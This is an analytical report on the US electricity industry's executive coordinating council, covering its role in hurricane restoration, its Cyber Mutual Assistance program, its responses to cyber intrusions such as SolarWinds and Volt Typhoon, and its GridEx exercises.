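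The delays were very uneven. New Orleans and Baton Rouge mostly had power again by then, but Entergy expected some coastal parishes to wait until September 29. Crews there had to rebuild parts of the distribution system, and some houses needed an electrician before anyone could safely reconnect them. In several northeastern states, which Ida reached as a much weaker storm, most customers had power again within a day.

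Helene, which made landfall in Florida on the night of September 26, 2024, allows a cleaner comparison because several states went through the same storm with the same council calls and the same national pool of crews. Of the three worst-hit states still on the Department of Energy's list, South Carolina started with the most outages, almost 1.4 million, and had restored 96 percent by October 7, according to the department's *Hurricane Helene Situation Report #11* (2024). North Carolina, which started with about 1 million, had restored 86 percent by then. It reached 95 percent only on October 11, two weeks after the peak, according to the department's *Hurricane Helene Situation Report #14* (2024). Floodwater, debris and washed-out mountain roads kept crews away from damaged equipment, and calls between executives could do little about those obstacles.

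Across the region, 94 percent of power had been restored by October 7. The Department of Energy's *Hurricane Helene Situation Report #13* (2024) lists 97 percent two days later, so the region reached 95 percent between 11 and 12 days after landfall.

Milton hit Florida's west coast on October 9, when about 145,000 of Helene's outages remained. Crews had restored power to 95 percent of affected customers by the morning of October 15, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Situation Report* (2024). These crews had several advantages over those in the Carolinas. More than 50,000 workers from at least 42 states were waiting in and near Florida before landfall, according to the Department of Energy's *Hurricane Milton Situation Report #7* (2024). Florida's utilities had also spent years strengthening their networks, under pressure from state regulators since the storms of 2004 and 2005.

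The public record of the council's own work is most complete for these two storms. Its leaders and their government counterparts began meeting on September 25, the day before Helene's landfall, according to the Department of Energy's *Readout of Energy Secretary Granholm and Deputy Secretary Turk's Conversation with Electricity* (2024). The Energy Secretary and her deputy joined a call on October 4. President Biden joined one on October 11, which EEI (2024) counted as the eighth council call since Helene became a hurricane. Eight calls in about 17 days is about one every two days, less often than the daily calls suggested in the public power association's playbook.

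The overlap between Hurricanes Helene and Milton is probably the strongest argument for a national body. Florida's utilities wanted as many crews as possible before Milton arrived, while whole communities in the Carolinas still had no power. DOE reported that utilities sent crews to Florida and kept those the Carolinas needed. Chief executives would find it harder to take needed crews from one region for another if they talked every second day with cabinet officials listening, but this is a guess about how people behave. The industry's ordinary allocation process is also meant to settle such conflicts. No hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025, so that season did not provide another test.

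### Puerto Rico after Maria

Irma passed Puerto Rico on September 6, 2017, and cut power to 70 percent of the island's electricity customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico*. On September 20, Maria crossed the island and left everyone without power. Officials at the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), the publicly owned monopoly, said the storm had damaged or destroyed more than 80 percent of the utility's transmission and distribution lines.

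Before either storm, PREPA already owed about $9 billion and had been in a form of bankruptcy since July. It had also canceled its program for trimming trees near power lines. FEMA officials told GAO that this contributed to the destruction of the grid.

The council quickly began preparing for a long restoration with the industry and federal agencies, Daily Energy Insider reported, and it put out releases on Puerto Rico on September 26 and 29. On September 26, while the council's executives were coordinating with Washington, PREPA, the utility at the center of the disaster, went outside that effort and signed a contract with Whitefish Energy Holdings, a small Montana company, to rebuild its lines.

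A letter reproduced by Vote Smart asked the Homeland Security inspector general to look into the contract and complained that PREPA had "reportedly" never contacted a mutual aid network first. PREPA did not request mutual assistance from mainland utilities until the end of October, about six weeks after landfall.

PREPA's choice was understandable. It had generally relied on its own employees after earlier storms, so it had little practice in calling for help from the mainland. Its executive director, Ricardo Ramos, said at the time that Whitefish, unlike another company he had considered, did not demand a large payment in advance. Mutual assistance would also have required PREPA to house and feed thousands of visiting workers on an island without power, and to reimburse them. PREPA was insolvent and could not credibly promise to do that without a federal guarantee.

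DHS OIG's *FEMA's Public Assistance Grant to PREPA and PREPA's Contracts with Whitefish* (2020) found that PREPA had followed federal procurement rules once it amended the Whitefish contract, but had not checked whether the company's prices were reasonable. The hourly rate for an apprentice lineman rose from $83 in Whitefish's proposal to $188 in the amended contract less than a month later. PREPA ran up more than $160 million in costs before it ended the contract on November 30, at the governor's request. A second contractor, Cobra Acquisitions, had a contract worth $200 million in October and $945 million by the end of February. The inspector general concluded that PREPA did not supervise Cobra's work closely enough.

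Help from other utilities arrived late and by several routes. *Puerto Rico* (Tribble, 2018), a slide presentation by the FEMA official who led the agency's infrastructure work there, distinguishes mutual assistance from support under a compact between states and from work that FEMA assigned to other federal agencies. Some crews from New York were on the island in the autumn, but most crews from mainland investor-owned utilities came in January 2018, almost four months after landfall.

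In February 2018, a fifth of PREPA's customers still had no power. On August 14, nearly 11 months after the storm, PREPA announced that it had restored power to everyone. This included only buildings that could safely receive electricity, so some people who had power before Maria were still without it.

GAO found several problems with the federal response. FEMA had asked the Army Corps of Engineers to lead the grid repairs, a role the Corps had never had before. FEMA had not planned for such a large federal role, and the Corps had no contract in place to start repairs immediately. Crews and materials also took longer to reach an island than they would have on the mainland. GAO's *Puerto Rico Electricity Grid Recovery* (2019) called for better information and coordination in the longer rebuilding effort. In April 2025 the island had another total blackout, which lasted almost two days. In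 a review after that blackout, GAO was still suggesting that the many organizations involved write down who does what and set up a way to coordinate their work.

An earlier request for mutual assistance could probably have prevented weeks of the delay, perhaps a couple of months, but not most of it. The damage was extreme, and shipping problems left crews waiting for materials such as wire. The US Virgin Islands, which the same hurricanes hit, took about five months to restore power with more ordinary federal support, but their system is far smaller, so the comparison is only suggestive.

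The council's committed executives and direct access to the federal government were not much use until PREPA asked for help and somebody could pay for it. The council could not make the request on PREPA's behalf. It isn't clear whether any chief executive or federal official pressed PREPA to ask sooner, which matters for judging the council. If several did and PREPA refused, the episode shows the limits of a voluntary system, but if nobody did, the council failed to apply pressure that its members' rank should have made easy to apply.

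### Beryl and the Houston utility

Hurricane Beryl struck the Texas coast in July 2024 as a Category 1 storm, far weaker than Ida or Milton. It still cut power to more than 2 million customers of CenterPoint Energy, which serves the Houston area, and many spent a week or more without air conditioning in extreme heat.

Much of the anger that followed was about CenterPoint's preparation. Nearby trees had brought down many of its lines. The company's public outage map had been offline since a storm in May, so customers couldn't find out when to expect power. It had also spent about $800 million to lease large mobile generators, most of which were of little use in restoring power to neighborhoods. The chief executive apologized, and state officials opened investigations.

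A national council could do little about any of this once the storm had arrived. It could help with a federal obstacle or press for more crews, but mutual assistance was already available, and CenterPoint received thousands of outside workers. A council call in July could not make up for tree trimming that a company should have done in the spring. The storm may not have met the council's conditions for a crisis.

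It is harder to say whether the council should have acted earlier. Chief executives know a lot about how well their peers prepare, but the council, unlike the nuclear industry's institute, does not evaluate companies. Its published list of releases includes none on Beryl, although the list does not cover every storm the council worked on. As of April 2026, the council's own roster listed neither CenterPoint nor any Puerto Rican utility.

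The two most criticized of these restorations involved companies that are not currently council members. Two cases prove very little, and membership would not have resolved PREPA's debts. But a council made up mostly of well-run companies may look more effective than it is, because those companies would have recovered reasonably quickly anyway. In Texas, the power to demand better preparation belonged to the state's regulators and legislators.

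### Does the council speed up restoration?

The council's members believe it speeds restoration. Tom Kent, one of its representatives for public power, told the American Public Power Association after Hurricanes Helene and Milton that "messaging and coordination drive the recovery effort." A weak form of this claim is sensible, because bad coordination can certainly slow a recovery, as it did in Puerto Rico. But there is almost no direct evidence for the stronger claim that the council makes restoration faster on the mainland.

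The table doesn't provide that evidence. The times do not fall steadily as the council gains experience. Ida came three years after Michael and took longer, and Milton took half as long as Helene even though the same people were holding the same calls. The times don't show that the council is useless either, because the storms did such different kinds of damage.

Even the number of workers is misleading. Ida had about 25 workers per thousand customers without power at the peak, compared with about 15 for Milton and 11 for Helene, yet restoration was slowest after Ida. Utilities send more workers where there is worse damage, which takes longer to repair. Comparing storms with and without the council's involvement would have the same problem, because the council becomes active in the worst events and could look harmful even if it helped.

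Stronger grids, by contrast, can make the council look more effective than it is. EEI itself reported after Milton that utilities' investments in Florida had allowed crews to restore power faster. Any speed gained from hardened lines shouldn't be credited to the council. Crew-sharing also changed at about the time the council took its present form, when EEI introduced a national process for allocating crews because Sandy had overwhelmed the regional groups. Simply comparing restoration times before and after 2013 would credit the council with the effects of both changes, along with whatever utilities and DOE learned from Sandy on their own.

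The timing in 2024 also suggests that the older mutual-aid networks do most of the early mobilizing. Utilities had committed nearly 50,000 workers by 5 p.m. on September 26, hours before Helene's landfall, according to EEI (2024). The council's leaders had held their first meeting on the storm only the day before, when public power crews were already on their way to Florida and Georgia. Mobilizing that many workers takes longer than one meeting, and the utilities would surely have done most of it without it.

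The council's most plausible contribution is clearing government obstacles, but states and agencies remove many of the common ones without any executive's help. Florida suspended its limits on truckers' driving hours on September 23, 2024, two days before the council's first meeting on Helene. Louisiana lifted bridge tolls and relaxed truck weight limits on August 27, 2021, two days before Ida's landfall, according to the Department of Energy's *Hurricanes Ida and Nicholas Update #20* (2021). States and agencies now issue such waivers almost routinely. The council may have helped make them routine through years of planning and exercises. If so, its main benefit would come from its work between storms, which a count of its crisis calls would not measure.

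Two kinds of evidence could separate the council's effect from other factors. The simpler is a log of requests. For each obstacle that reached a council call, it would record when a utility first reported the problem, whether staff had already tried to fix it, when an official decided, and how many crews sat idle while they waited. A few cases in which crews waited two days for an answer from staff and then got one within an hour of a chief executive's call would be persuasive. The council's secretariat could presumably compile this log from its notes and remove sensitive details.

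The other is a statistical comparison of how quickly outages fell in each county, adjusted for wind, flooding, tree cover, broken poles and the number of crews. The best version would compare storms just severe enough to activate the council with storms just below that level, since those should otherwise be similar. But there are few such storms, and the council does not publish a list of its activations. The most useful public data on outages by county begin in 2014, after the council had taken its present form, so researchers have no good earlier baseline.

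There seems to be no published study of either kind. My guess is that the council saves hours, and occasionally days, on problems that need a senior decision, but that its effect on the date when 95 percent of customers have power again is too small to detect in the existing figures.

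## How does Cyber Mutual Assistance work, and has it been used?

Cyber Mutual Assistance (CMA) is a program through which utilities lend each other cyber experts, advice and equipment. The council started it in 2016 and modeled it on storm mutual assistance. Joining is free, no member has to help another, and a utility that receives help repays the cost. More than 190 organizations belong. There seems to be no public record of how often members have asked for help, so it is hard to tell whether the program works.

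### Where the program came from

On December 23, 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. It was the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. Thousands of fake calls clogged the utilities' switchboards, so customers couldn't get through, according to Ohio Cooperative Living's *Cyber counter-attack*. Workers switched to manual operation and restored power in about three hours.

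A month earlier, more than 4,400 people had taken part in GridEx III, a larger version of NERC's 2013 exercise that again included a separate session for executives and senior officials.

In an April 2017 description of the program, the ESCC attributes it to exercises in North America and unnamed "major destructive cyber incidents overseas", most likely in Ukraine. In a fact sheet two months later, the council said that the attack there and GridEx III had led it to study how to run the grid by hand or in other degraded conditions. The two events happened too close together to tell from the dates which mattered more. The second attack on Ukraine's grid, in December 2016, came too late to have prompted the program, because a working group on cyber mutual assistance existed by March 2016 and the program's first legal agreement is dated June 15, 2016.

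The council built the program gradually, starting with a pool of experts who could advise other utilities. In June 2017, it was still describing a task force whose job was to develop the program.

### Who belongs

At first, only organizations that provided electricity or materially supported its provision could join. The ESCC later described the program as an extension of mutual assistance in both the electricity and gas industries. Gas utilities, Canadian companies and some regional grid operators now take part.

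By July 2021 the members included most of New York's major utilities and more than 155 other organizations. An undated ESCC brochure gives a total of more than 175, and the ESCC reported more than 190 in April 2026. Both brochures say the members serve over 85 percent of US electricity and natural gas customers, so the newer members were probably small, or the ESCC did not update the percentage.

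The 85 percent figure counts the customers of every company that has signed up, whether or not the company could spare anyone in an emergency. The figure is high although few companies belong. Even if every member were an electricity provider, only about 6 percent of the country's 3,200 providers would have joined. Most of those that have not joined must be small, and small utilities are the most likely to need outside experts. Some may have indirect access through a larger organization, but the council does not publish how many.

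### From joining to repayment

To join, a utility signs a mutual non-disclosure agreement and names a coordinator. The coordinator must be a senior employee who has authority to act for the company and knows enough about both its office computers and its control systems to make or answer a wide range of requests. When another member asks for help, the coordinator works out what the company can spare.

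The American Public Power Association's *Public Power Cyber Incident Response Playbook* reproduces the June 2016 version of the agreement. The agreement covers everything that members disclose through the program, including requests for help and whatever a visiting expert sees on the host's screens. Members can't share this information with third parties without permission, and they may use it only for the program or to deal with a cyber emergency that threatens their own systems. The second use gives members a selfish reason to help, because an expert who has seen an attack on another member's network can check their own network for it.

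Open-records laws often apply to city-owned utilities, which makes it harder for them to keep information confidential. Under the agreement, they must warn the other companies concerned when somebody requests the records, and they can release only what their lawyers conclude in writing that the law requires. A member that receives a subpoena must tell the others within five business days and can then comply after another seven. Members can leave on ten days' notice, but their duty of confidentiality lasts ten more years. Any amendment needs the written consent of every member, which is probably difficult to get from 190 members if the rule still stands.

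A member can ask for help at any time, without the council's approval and even if the incident doesn't meet the conditions for a national crisis. It may also ask before an attack, for example when it learns of a serious weakness in its software. The coordinator can write to one company, several companies or all of them, or go to a committee of coordinators. A small utility can choose to be represented by a larger one or by a joint action agency, through which city-owned utilities pool purchases and services. The representative must also sign the non-disclosure agreement. It can pass on requests but can't commit the utility to anything.

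Each coordinator who receives the request decides whether to offer help. The help may be people, services or equipment, and experts can often work by video call. The council describes it as "advisory" and short-term, so the host's employees presumably do most of the work on its systems.

The two companies still have to agree on who will help, for how long, what they may touch and what the host will pay for, because the non-disclosure agreement does not cover these terms. It also does not settle who pays if a visiting expert shuts down the wrong server. It disclaims any warranty about the information that members share, but that is much narrower than a release from liability for damage. The public power association advises utilities to review "legal agreements" before an incident and mentions a step-by-step playbook on a members' website, so the missing terms may be there. Outsiders can't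 tell whether the terms for cyber experts are as settled as those for line crews.

Afterward, the host reimburses the lender's expenses, as it would after a storm, so the lender cannot expect a profit to make up for the risk.

Members also get services between incidents, which probably make up most of the program's ordinary activity. According to the American Public Power Association, members meet in person twice a year to train, run exercises and get to know each other. New members receive playbooks and cyber tools, and all members can attend briefings on emerging threats and geopolitical events, according to the association's *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* Members also alert each other to incidents. These services would be useful even if members never sent each other experts, because a warning can reach 190 companies at once, while an expert can help only one or two.

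### A hypothetical ransomware attack

The case below and its numbers are hypothetical, but its scale is realistic. In 2021, ransomware hit Wiregrass Electric Cooperative in Alabama, which serves about 22,000 members. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the cooperative took its account and payment systems offline for maintenance and as a precaution.

Suppose a cooperative has 20,000 members and three people in its IT department. Early one Monday, ransomware encrypts its billing, email and outage-management servers, but the power stays on. The cooperative joined the program two years ago, so it has already signed the non-disclosure agreement.

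| Time | What happens | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Staff disconnect the control system from the office network and call the cooperative's lawyer, its insurer and the FBI | None |
| Monday afternoon | The coordinator asks six other members for help | None |
| Monday evening | Two members offer experts, three have nobody suitable, and one refuses because it runs the same software and wants its staff at home | None |
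| Tuesday to Friday | Experts advise by video call on which backups are safe and what to rebuild first | Two, remotely |
| The following Monday to Friday | Engineers help the cooperative's staff check the control system before they reconnect it | Two, on site |
| Week six | The lenders send their bills | None |

The experts have worked a total of 18 days. At $1,000 a day plus $4,000 for travel, the cooperative owes $22,000. Its own staff and the insurer's contractors might need another month to rebuild everything, so the program has supplied only a small part of the labor. The program's help in the second week may be the most useful, because a general computer security firm is less likely to have people who know how a utility's control system should behave.

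Real cooperatives can also get help elsewhere. When ransomware hit the cooperative DMEA, its cyber insurance included an incident response team, according to NRECA's *Not the Same Co-op*, and its chief executive also hired a security firm. A utility with good insurance may see little need to ask its peers for more than advice.

### Why experts are harder to lend than line crews

Three months before the program's first agreement, the Army Cyber Institute led a one-day workshop on the idea at West Point. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the discussions. In *Cyber Mutual Assistance Workshop Report*, Monken, Maymi and colleagues (2018) noted that the regional storm groups already had a legal and financial structure for sharing, but used it only for routine resources such as bucket trucks, line workers, poles and wires.

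The participants listed 52 distinct skills that utilities would need to borrow. Thirty matched a standard federal list of cybersecurity work, such as digital forensics and malware analysis. Ten concerned the control systems that run power plants and substations. The other twelve included leading a mixed team, managing vendors, and getting office-computer and control-system staff to work together. A utility can hire a firm for most of the first thirty, so the main reason to borrow from another utility is to get the other 22, which few people have.

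The workshop identified real difficulties, but it was a brainstorming session held before the program started, so it could not evaluate how the program worked. The organizations present included Exelon, NextEra Energy, NERC, EEI and US Cyber Command, but no city-owned utility or cooperative. The small utilities that would need to borrow help most often therefore had little say in the list.

Utilities' control systems differ much more than their power lines do. A visiting line worker has seen most kinds of pole before, but an expert on one company's control system may not recognize another's. Much of the equipment is old, and its makers never meant it to be on a network. Monken and colleagues cited interviews with vendors suggesting that only 10 to 20 percent of companies installed the security updates for their control systems. That figure dates from about 2013 and may have improved. Updating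 a substation's equipment can itself cause an outage, so an outsider who updates it as they would an office computer could black out a neighborhood.

Visiting experts also need access that companies rarely give anyone. To find an intruder, they may need administrator passwords, network maps and logs, which would be just as useful to an attacker. The host has to trust both the experts and their employer's security. The workshop's organizers listed background checks and security clearances as requirements, but doing those checks during an attack would take days. AI developers would also be opening their systems to direct rivals, whereas utilities rarely compete for each other's customers.

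Limiting help to advice reduces this risk, but advice is only useful to a utility with people who can act on it. At smaller public power utilities, a team of two to five technical staff and managers often leads the whole response. After three days without sleep, they may need somebody to do the work for them.

The most serious difficulty is that a cyberattack may simultaneously hit every company that could lend experts. Crews in Ohio are free to travel after a hurricane in Florida, but a flaw in software that hundreds of utilities use gives all of them, even those that haven't been attacked, a reason to keep their experts at home. Companies can usually tell when a storm is coming and when it has passed, but they may not know for weeks whether an intruder has reached their own network.

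In May 2026 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance telling utilities not to count on outside help in a conflict where attackers already have some access to their control networks. According to POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026), it advises utilities to plan for safe operation "for weeks to months while isolated". Experts could still visit an isolated utility, but they could not connect to its control system remotely. Cyber Mutual Assistance is therefore likely to be most useful when one or a few companies are in trouble, and least useful in a coordinated national attack, the kind of emergency that brought chief executives into the council.

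Secrecy makes mutual assistance harder. The public power association tells utilities to consult a lawyer before they notify anyone outside the company. That is sound legal advice, but following it uses up hours in which a warning could help others. Federal law protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack, but the law was due to expire in December 2026 (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*). In January 2026, EEI official Scott Aaronson told Congress that a government agency might ask a utility to let a threat persist so that investigators could study it (Aaronson, 2026, *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson*). That utility might then be unable to tell its peers what was wrong or let them help remove the threat.

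Independent research casts some doubt on using storm response as a model for cyber response. In *Analysis of Energy Delivery Sector Malware Attack Response Mechanisms*, an MIT master's thesis, Sapienza (2019) concluded that the industry's practice of handling every kind of disaster in broadly the same way was not enough to keep the grid secure. He mainly blamed the industry's cybersecurity culture. He studied the whole response system rather than Cyber Mutual Assistance in particular, and the industry has had seven years to improve since. Still, his findings suggest that mutual aid can't make up for weak security at individual companies.

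### Why New York had to approve it

Sharing equipment is legally harder than sharing advice because a regulated utility can't freely give away or lease out property that its customers have paid for. In New York, large utilities need the Public Service Commission's approval for such transfers, and an approval process that takes months is too slow to help during an attack.

In February 2021, seven of New York's largest electricity and gas companies or their owners, including Consolidated Edison and National Grid, asked the commission to approve transfers under Cyber Mutual Assistance in advance. Three months later, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. *New York clears gas, electric utilities to share assets during cyberattacks* (Paul, 2021) reports that the commission agreed to the request on July 15. The approval lets the companies lease or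 transfer property to any other member in the United States or Canada, to help with the response or replace damaged equipment. New York utilities that join later get the same permission. The state had approved similar transfers of spare transformers in 2007.

The commission had to consider whether lending would harm service to New York's own customers. It decided that lending would not, because members have no duty to answer a request, according to T&D World's *New York Commission Strengthens Utility Cybersecurity Protections*. The voluntary design therefore helped the program win the commission's approval. A binding promise would help a utility under attack more, but regulators would find it much harder to accept because it could send away equipment that local customers needed.

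The decision also means that for the program's first five years, New York's biggest utilities, most of which were already members, apparently could not have lent equipment through it without first asking the commission. Companies in other states may face similar rules, so a membership count does not show how many could send help when an incident occurs.

### Has anyone used it?

Some members have probably used Cyber Mutual Assistance, but the public evidence does not show how often, for which incidents or with what result. The American Public Power Association's playbook says the program is used both in emergencies and to prepare for serious threats, but gives no example of either. The council's April 2026 brochure gives the number of members but not the number of requests for help. Aaronson praised mutual assistance in general when he testified to Congress on cyber and physical threats to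 the grid, but he did not mention this program or cite a case of cyber help.

The program has not faced the emergency the council designed it for. Ball (2025) told Congress that, as of December 2025, no cyberattack had caused customers in North America to lose power. Any requests for help so far have probably concerned office computers, suspected intrusions or precautions. It is unclear whether members have sent experts to work on each other's systems or have only exchanged information. Exchanging information more likely accounts for most of the program's use, since alerts and briefings are a routine part of it.

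The state association of electric cooperatives in Illinois has been organizing its members' computer staff into a cyber mutual aid group to help cooperatives rebuild their systems, according to NRECA's *G&Ts, Statewides and Large Co-ops Lead Unified Charge on Cybersecurity*. Rebuilding takes more labor than the short-term advice that the national program offers, which may be why the cooperatives are forming their own group. They might also just prefer help from neighbors, who can drive over and may run the same software.

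The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody uses the program, because its rules would keep any cases confidential. The non-disclosure agreement covers each request, and the 2016 version extends this to any "aggregation, consolidation, or listing" of what members disclose. On a strict reading, even publishing a count of requests would require consent from the companies that made them. A utility has good reason to keep its name off such a list, since publicity could attract lawsuits or more attackers.

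The council can't fairly ask outsiders to believe results that its members have agreed not to disclose. The public record supports the claim that Cyber Mutual Assistance exists, has lasted ten years and has signed up most of the large companies, but not that it has shortened an incident or prevented an outage. The council could ask the companies involved to let it publish anonymous annual figures on how many requests members made, how many received an offer, how long the first offer took, and how many days experts worked on site.

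## How well has the council dealt with cyber threats to the grid?

The council has helped spread warnings about cyber threats and rehearse for an attack on the grid, but there is little public evidence that its executives changed the outcome of a real intrusion. In the main episodes since 2020, somebody else found the problem, and technical staff did most of the work that followed. Binding security standards probably protect large power plants and high-voltage lines more than the council does.

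Secrecy makes the council's role hard to judge. In its April 2026 brochure, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council describes its work after Hurricane Sandy and during COVID-19, but names none of the intrusions below. Executives with security clearances may have made important decisions that nobody can discuss, so outsiders can't give the council credit for them.

### How a warning reaches a utility

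Utilities get most of their threat information from the E-ISAC and DOE. The E-ISAC also manages a program, funded jointly by DOE and the industry, to exchange classified and unclassified threat information and look for patterns across companies.

Sharing information about a cyber threat doesn't require a meeting of chief executives. In December 2018, for example, the US government announced that a hacking group known as APT10 was running a campaign of theft. DOE held two conference calls about it, one with industry and state regulators. A DOE official called this "seemingly a small act", Daily Energy Insider reported, but said that giving companies and states the same information at the same time improved coordination.

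The council has pushed for a better system for analyzing and sharing threat information. In 2015 it formed a committee of industry leaders to advise the E-ISAC on doing both faster, according to the ESCC. The committee was still in place in 2026, when NERC listed its chair among the speakers at a June trustees' meeting (NERC, 2026).

One obstacle is that NERC both operates the E-ISAC and enforces security rules, so a utility might worry that reporting a problem will lead to a fine. The E-ISAC has invited utility staff to spend several days with its analysts, partly to show them that it works separately from enforcement. Only eight of the industry's more than 3,000 providers had taken part when Daily Energy Insider described the program.

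### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

In December 2020 the security company FireEye was investigating a break-in to its own systems when it discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye published its findings on December 13, and the council's leaders spoke with federal officials within days. NERC sent an alert that required companies under its rules to answer questions about their exposure to the software. The following April, NERC said that about a quarter of the utilities that share information with it had installed the compromised software. No customers lost power, and the hackers seem mainly to have wanted to spy on government agencies and technology companies.

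The decisions the executives made on their calls aren't public. They could have made sure that their companies gave the search enough people and money. But every utility could learn what to look for from the details FireEye published, whether or not its chief executive had been on a call. GAO's January 2022 review of the federal response, which covered the agencies and not the council, found that agencies had struggled to share information with each other quickly.

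Colonial Pipeline discovered ransomware on its office computers in May 2021 and shut down its fuel pipeline for five days as a precaution. The company belonged to the oil and gas subsector, so the electricity council had at most a supporting role, and the episode is useful here mainly as a comparison. Pipeline operators also had an industry council, but federal security guidelines for them were voluntary, and in 2018 GAO had found weaknesses in how the government oversaw the operators. Within weeks of the shutdown, the Transportation Security Administration began issuing mandatory orders.

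In April 2021 the Biden administration, with the council's support, began a 100-day campaign to get electric utilities to monitor their control systems for intruders. By late July, the White House said, more than 150 utilities with almost 90 million residential customers had installed suitable technology or agreed to.

This is probably the best evidence for the voluntary approach, because companies did something that could be counted. But the count combines installations with promises to install, it comes from the administration that ran the campaign, and some of the companies would surely have bought the equipment anyway.

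### Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Volt Typhoon

In early 2022, the federal government learned of the danger first. Its agencies warned that Russia might attack American infrastructure in retaliation for sanctions and US support of Ukraine, and in March President Biden urged companies to strengthen their defenses immediately. In April, DOE and other agencies published a warning about hacking tools designed for industrial control equipment. The security company Dragos, which had analyzed the tools, believed that defenders had found them before anyone used them to cause damage.

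The council gave officials a quick way to reach the industry's leaders, many of whom had recently rehearsed an attack in GridEx VI, the November 2021 round of the industry's main security exercise. According to RTO Insider, NERC and federal representatives said the exercise had helped the industry prepare for the threats it then faced. They may well be right, but NERC runs the exercise and the government takes part. Russia did not black out any part of the US grid, so nobody learned how well the preparations would have worked.

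The Chinese intrusions are more troubling because the hackers kept their access. In May 2023, Microsoft and several governments disclosed that a group linked to the Chinese state, which Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had entered American infrastructure networks. In February 2024, US agencies said the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict.

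One victim was the public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers had access for more than 300 days, according to T&D World's *The Case for Embedding Cybersecurity in Grid Modernization*. The utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI in November 2023. Neither its staff nor the industry's information-sharing arrangements had detected it. Intelligence agencies also missed the campaign for years, so it would be unfair to blame chief executives for missing it. Still, the case shows that the council can do little about an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

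Small utilities remain a weak point. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior DOE official, said in March 2026 that hackers had probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting to choose when to act. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that he was particularly worried about the power supply to military bases, because some bases depend on rural municipal utilities with one person working on IT.

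The council can reach such a utility through the public power association but can't give it a security team. The federal cybersecurity agency has started to assess whether operators could keep running while cut off from outside networks, and is giving priority to infrastructure that matters for defense, according to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift in How the U.S. Government* (2026).

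### AI models that find software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave a coalition called Project Glasswing access to the model so that the coalition's members could find and fix flaws before attackers did. The launch partners included large technology companies and a bank but no electric utility.

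Utilities had good reason to want access. POWER's *Project Glasswing* pointed out that many run decades-old control systems and need days to install a security update. Palo Alto Networks, a coalition member that sells security products, said the fastest AI-assisted attacks already went from break-in to stolen data in 25 minutes.

Duke Energy and other utilities got access to Anthropic's Mythos models in late summer, after months of requests to the company and the government, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic para detectar* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. They have since been testing the models and building them into their defenses. They got some indirect help earlier from Dragos, which joined the coalition by June and used Mythos on its own products, which protect energy and water networks. But utilities had no direct use of the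 tool between April and July, when the coalition's members reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, by Anthropic's count.

Duke's chief executive sits on the council, which seems well suited to making a joint request to senior officials for a powerful defensive tool. Infobae mentions no action by the council, though it may have asked privately. It also isn't clear whether Anthropic or the government was responsible for the wait. If it was Anthropic, the council's usual advantage, its access to federal officials, would have helped less.

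In its April brochure, the council said only that AI brings "novel and unknown challenges" along with greater capabilities. DOE has announced more specific work. Andrew McClure, who took over its cybersecurity and emergency office in the summer, said in September that AI was among the top three priorities across the office's 32 programs, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Cyber Chief Warns Industry*. The office is exploring AI for defense and trying to secure AI systems. McClure told security companies that "nobody's coming to save us", meaning that government and industry would have to do the work.

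MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reported that in November he cited Project Armor, a five-year program of assessments and upgrades at critical energy sites. The program makes sense for replacing old equipment, but attackers with new AI tools may be ready to strike before it is finished. Several utilities are also preparing for AI threats through the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of nearly 50 companies in six sectors that is separate from the council, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*.

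### The GridEx exercises

The council does its most visible cyber work at GridEx, an exercise the E-ISAC runs every two years. For two days, hundreds of organizations test their emergency plans by responding from their own sites to the same simulated attack. Chief executives and senior officials talk through their decisions in a separate tabletop session. The council counted 32 of these executives and officials at the 2015 session.

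The eighth GridEx exercise took place on November 18 and 19, 2025, with the tabletop on November 20. NERC released its report on March 2, 2026. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). Utility Dive reported that, in the scenario, a hostile state mounted a coordinated attack on the grid and drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station.

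| Round | Participation | Gaps that led to recommendations or later work |
|---|---|---|
| GridEx II (2013) | More than 2,000 people | No stockpile of large transformers |
| GridEx III (2015) | More than 360 organizations, 4,400 people | How to run a damaged grid by hand or with backup systems |
| GridEx VII (2023) | About 250 organizations | Voice and data links, energy markets in a long disruption, coordination between governments and industry |
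| GridEx VIII (2025) | 378 organizations, over 28,000 people | Communication between the council and grid controllers, power for defense sites, unclear rules on drones |

The American Public Power Association reported that participation in GridEx rose by 48 percent between 2023 and 2025. That increase was in the number of organizations, but 2023 was a low year, and the 2025 figure is only slightly above the one for 2015. The number of people has grown far more, to over 28,000 according to SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026), although the organizers may have counted people differently ten years earlier. MRO, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, reports in *GridEx VIII New Tools More Players and Options for Every Sized Utility* that 70 percent more small and medium utilities took part than in 2023. This change is more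 useful because small utilities get the least practice.

In the most awkward finding of the latest round, NERC recommended that the council itself and the reliability coordinators improve their communication so that they can keep coordinating in a large-scale emergency, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. Reliability coordinators are control centers that monitor the high-voltage grid across whole regions and can order companies to act to keep it stable. Their staff would be the first to know which areas were about to lose power.

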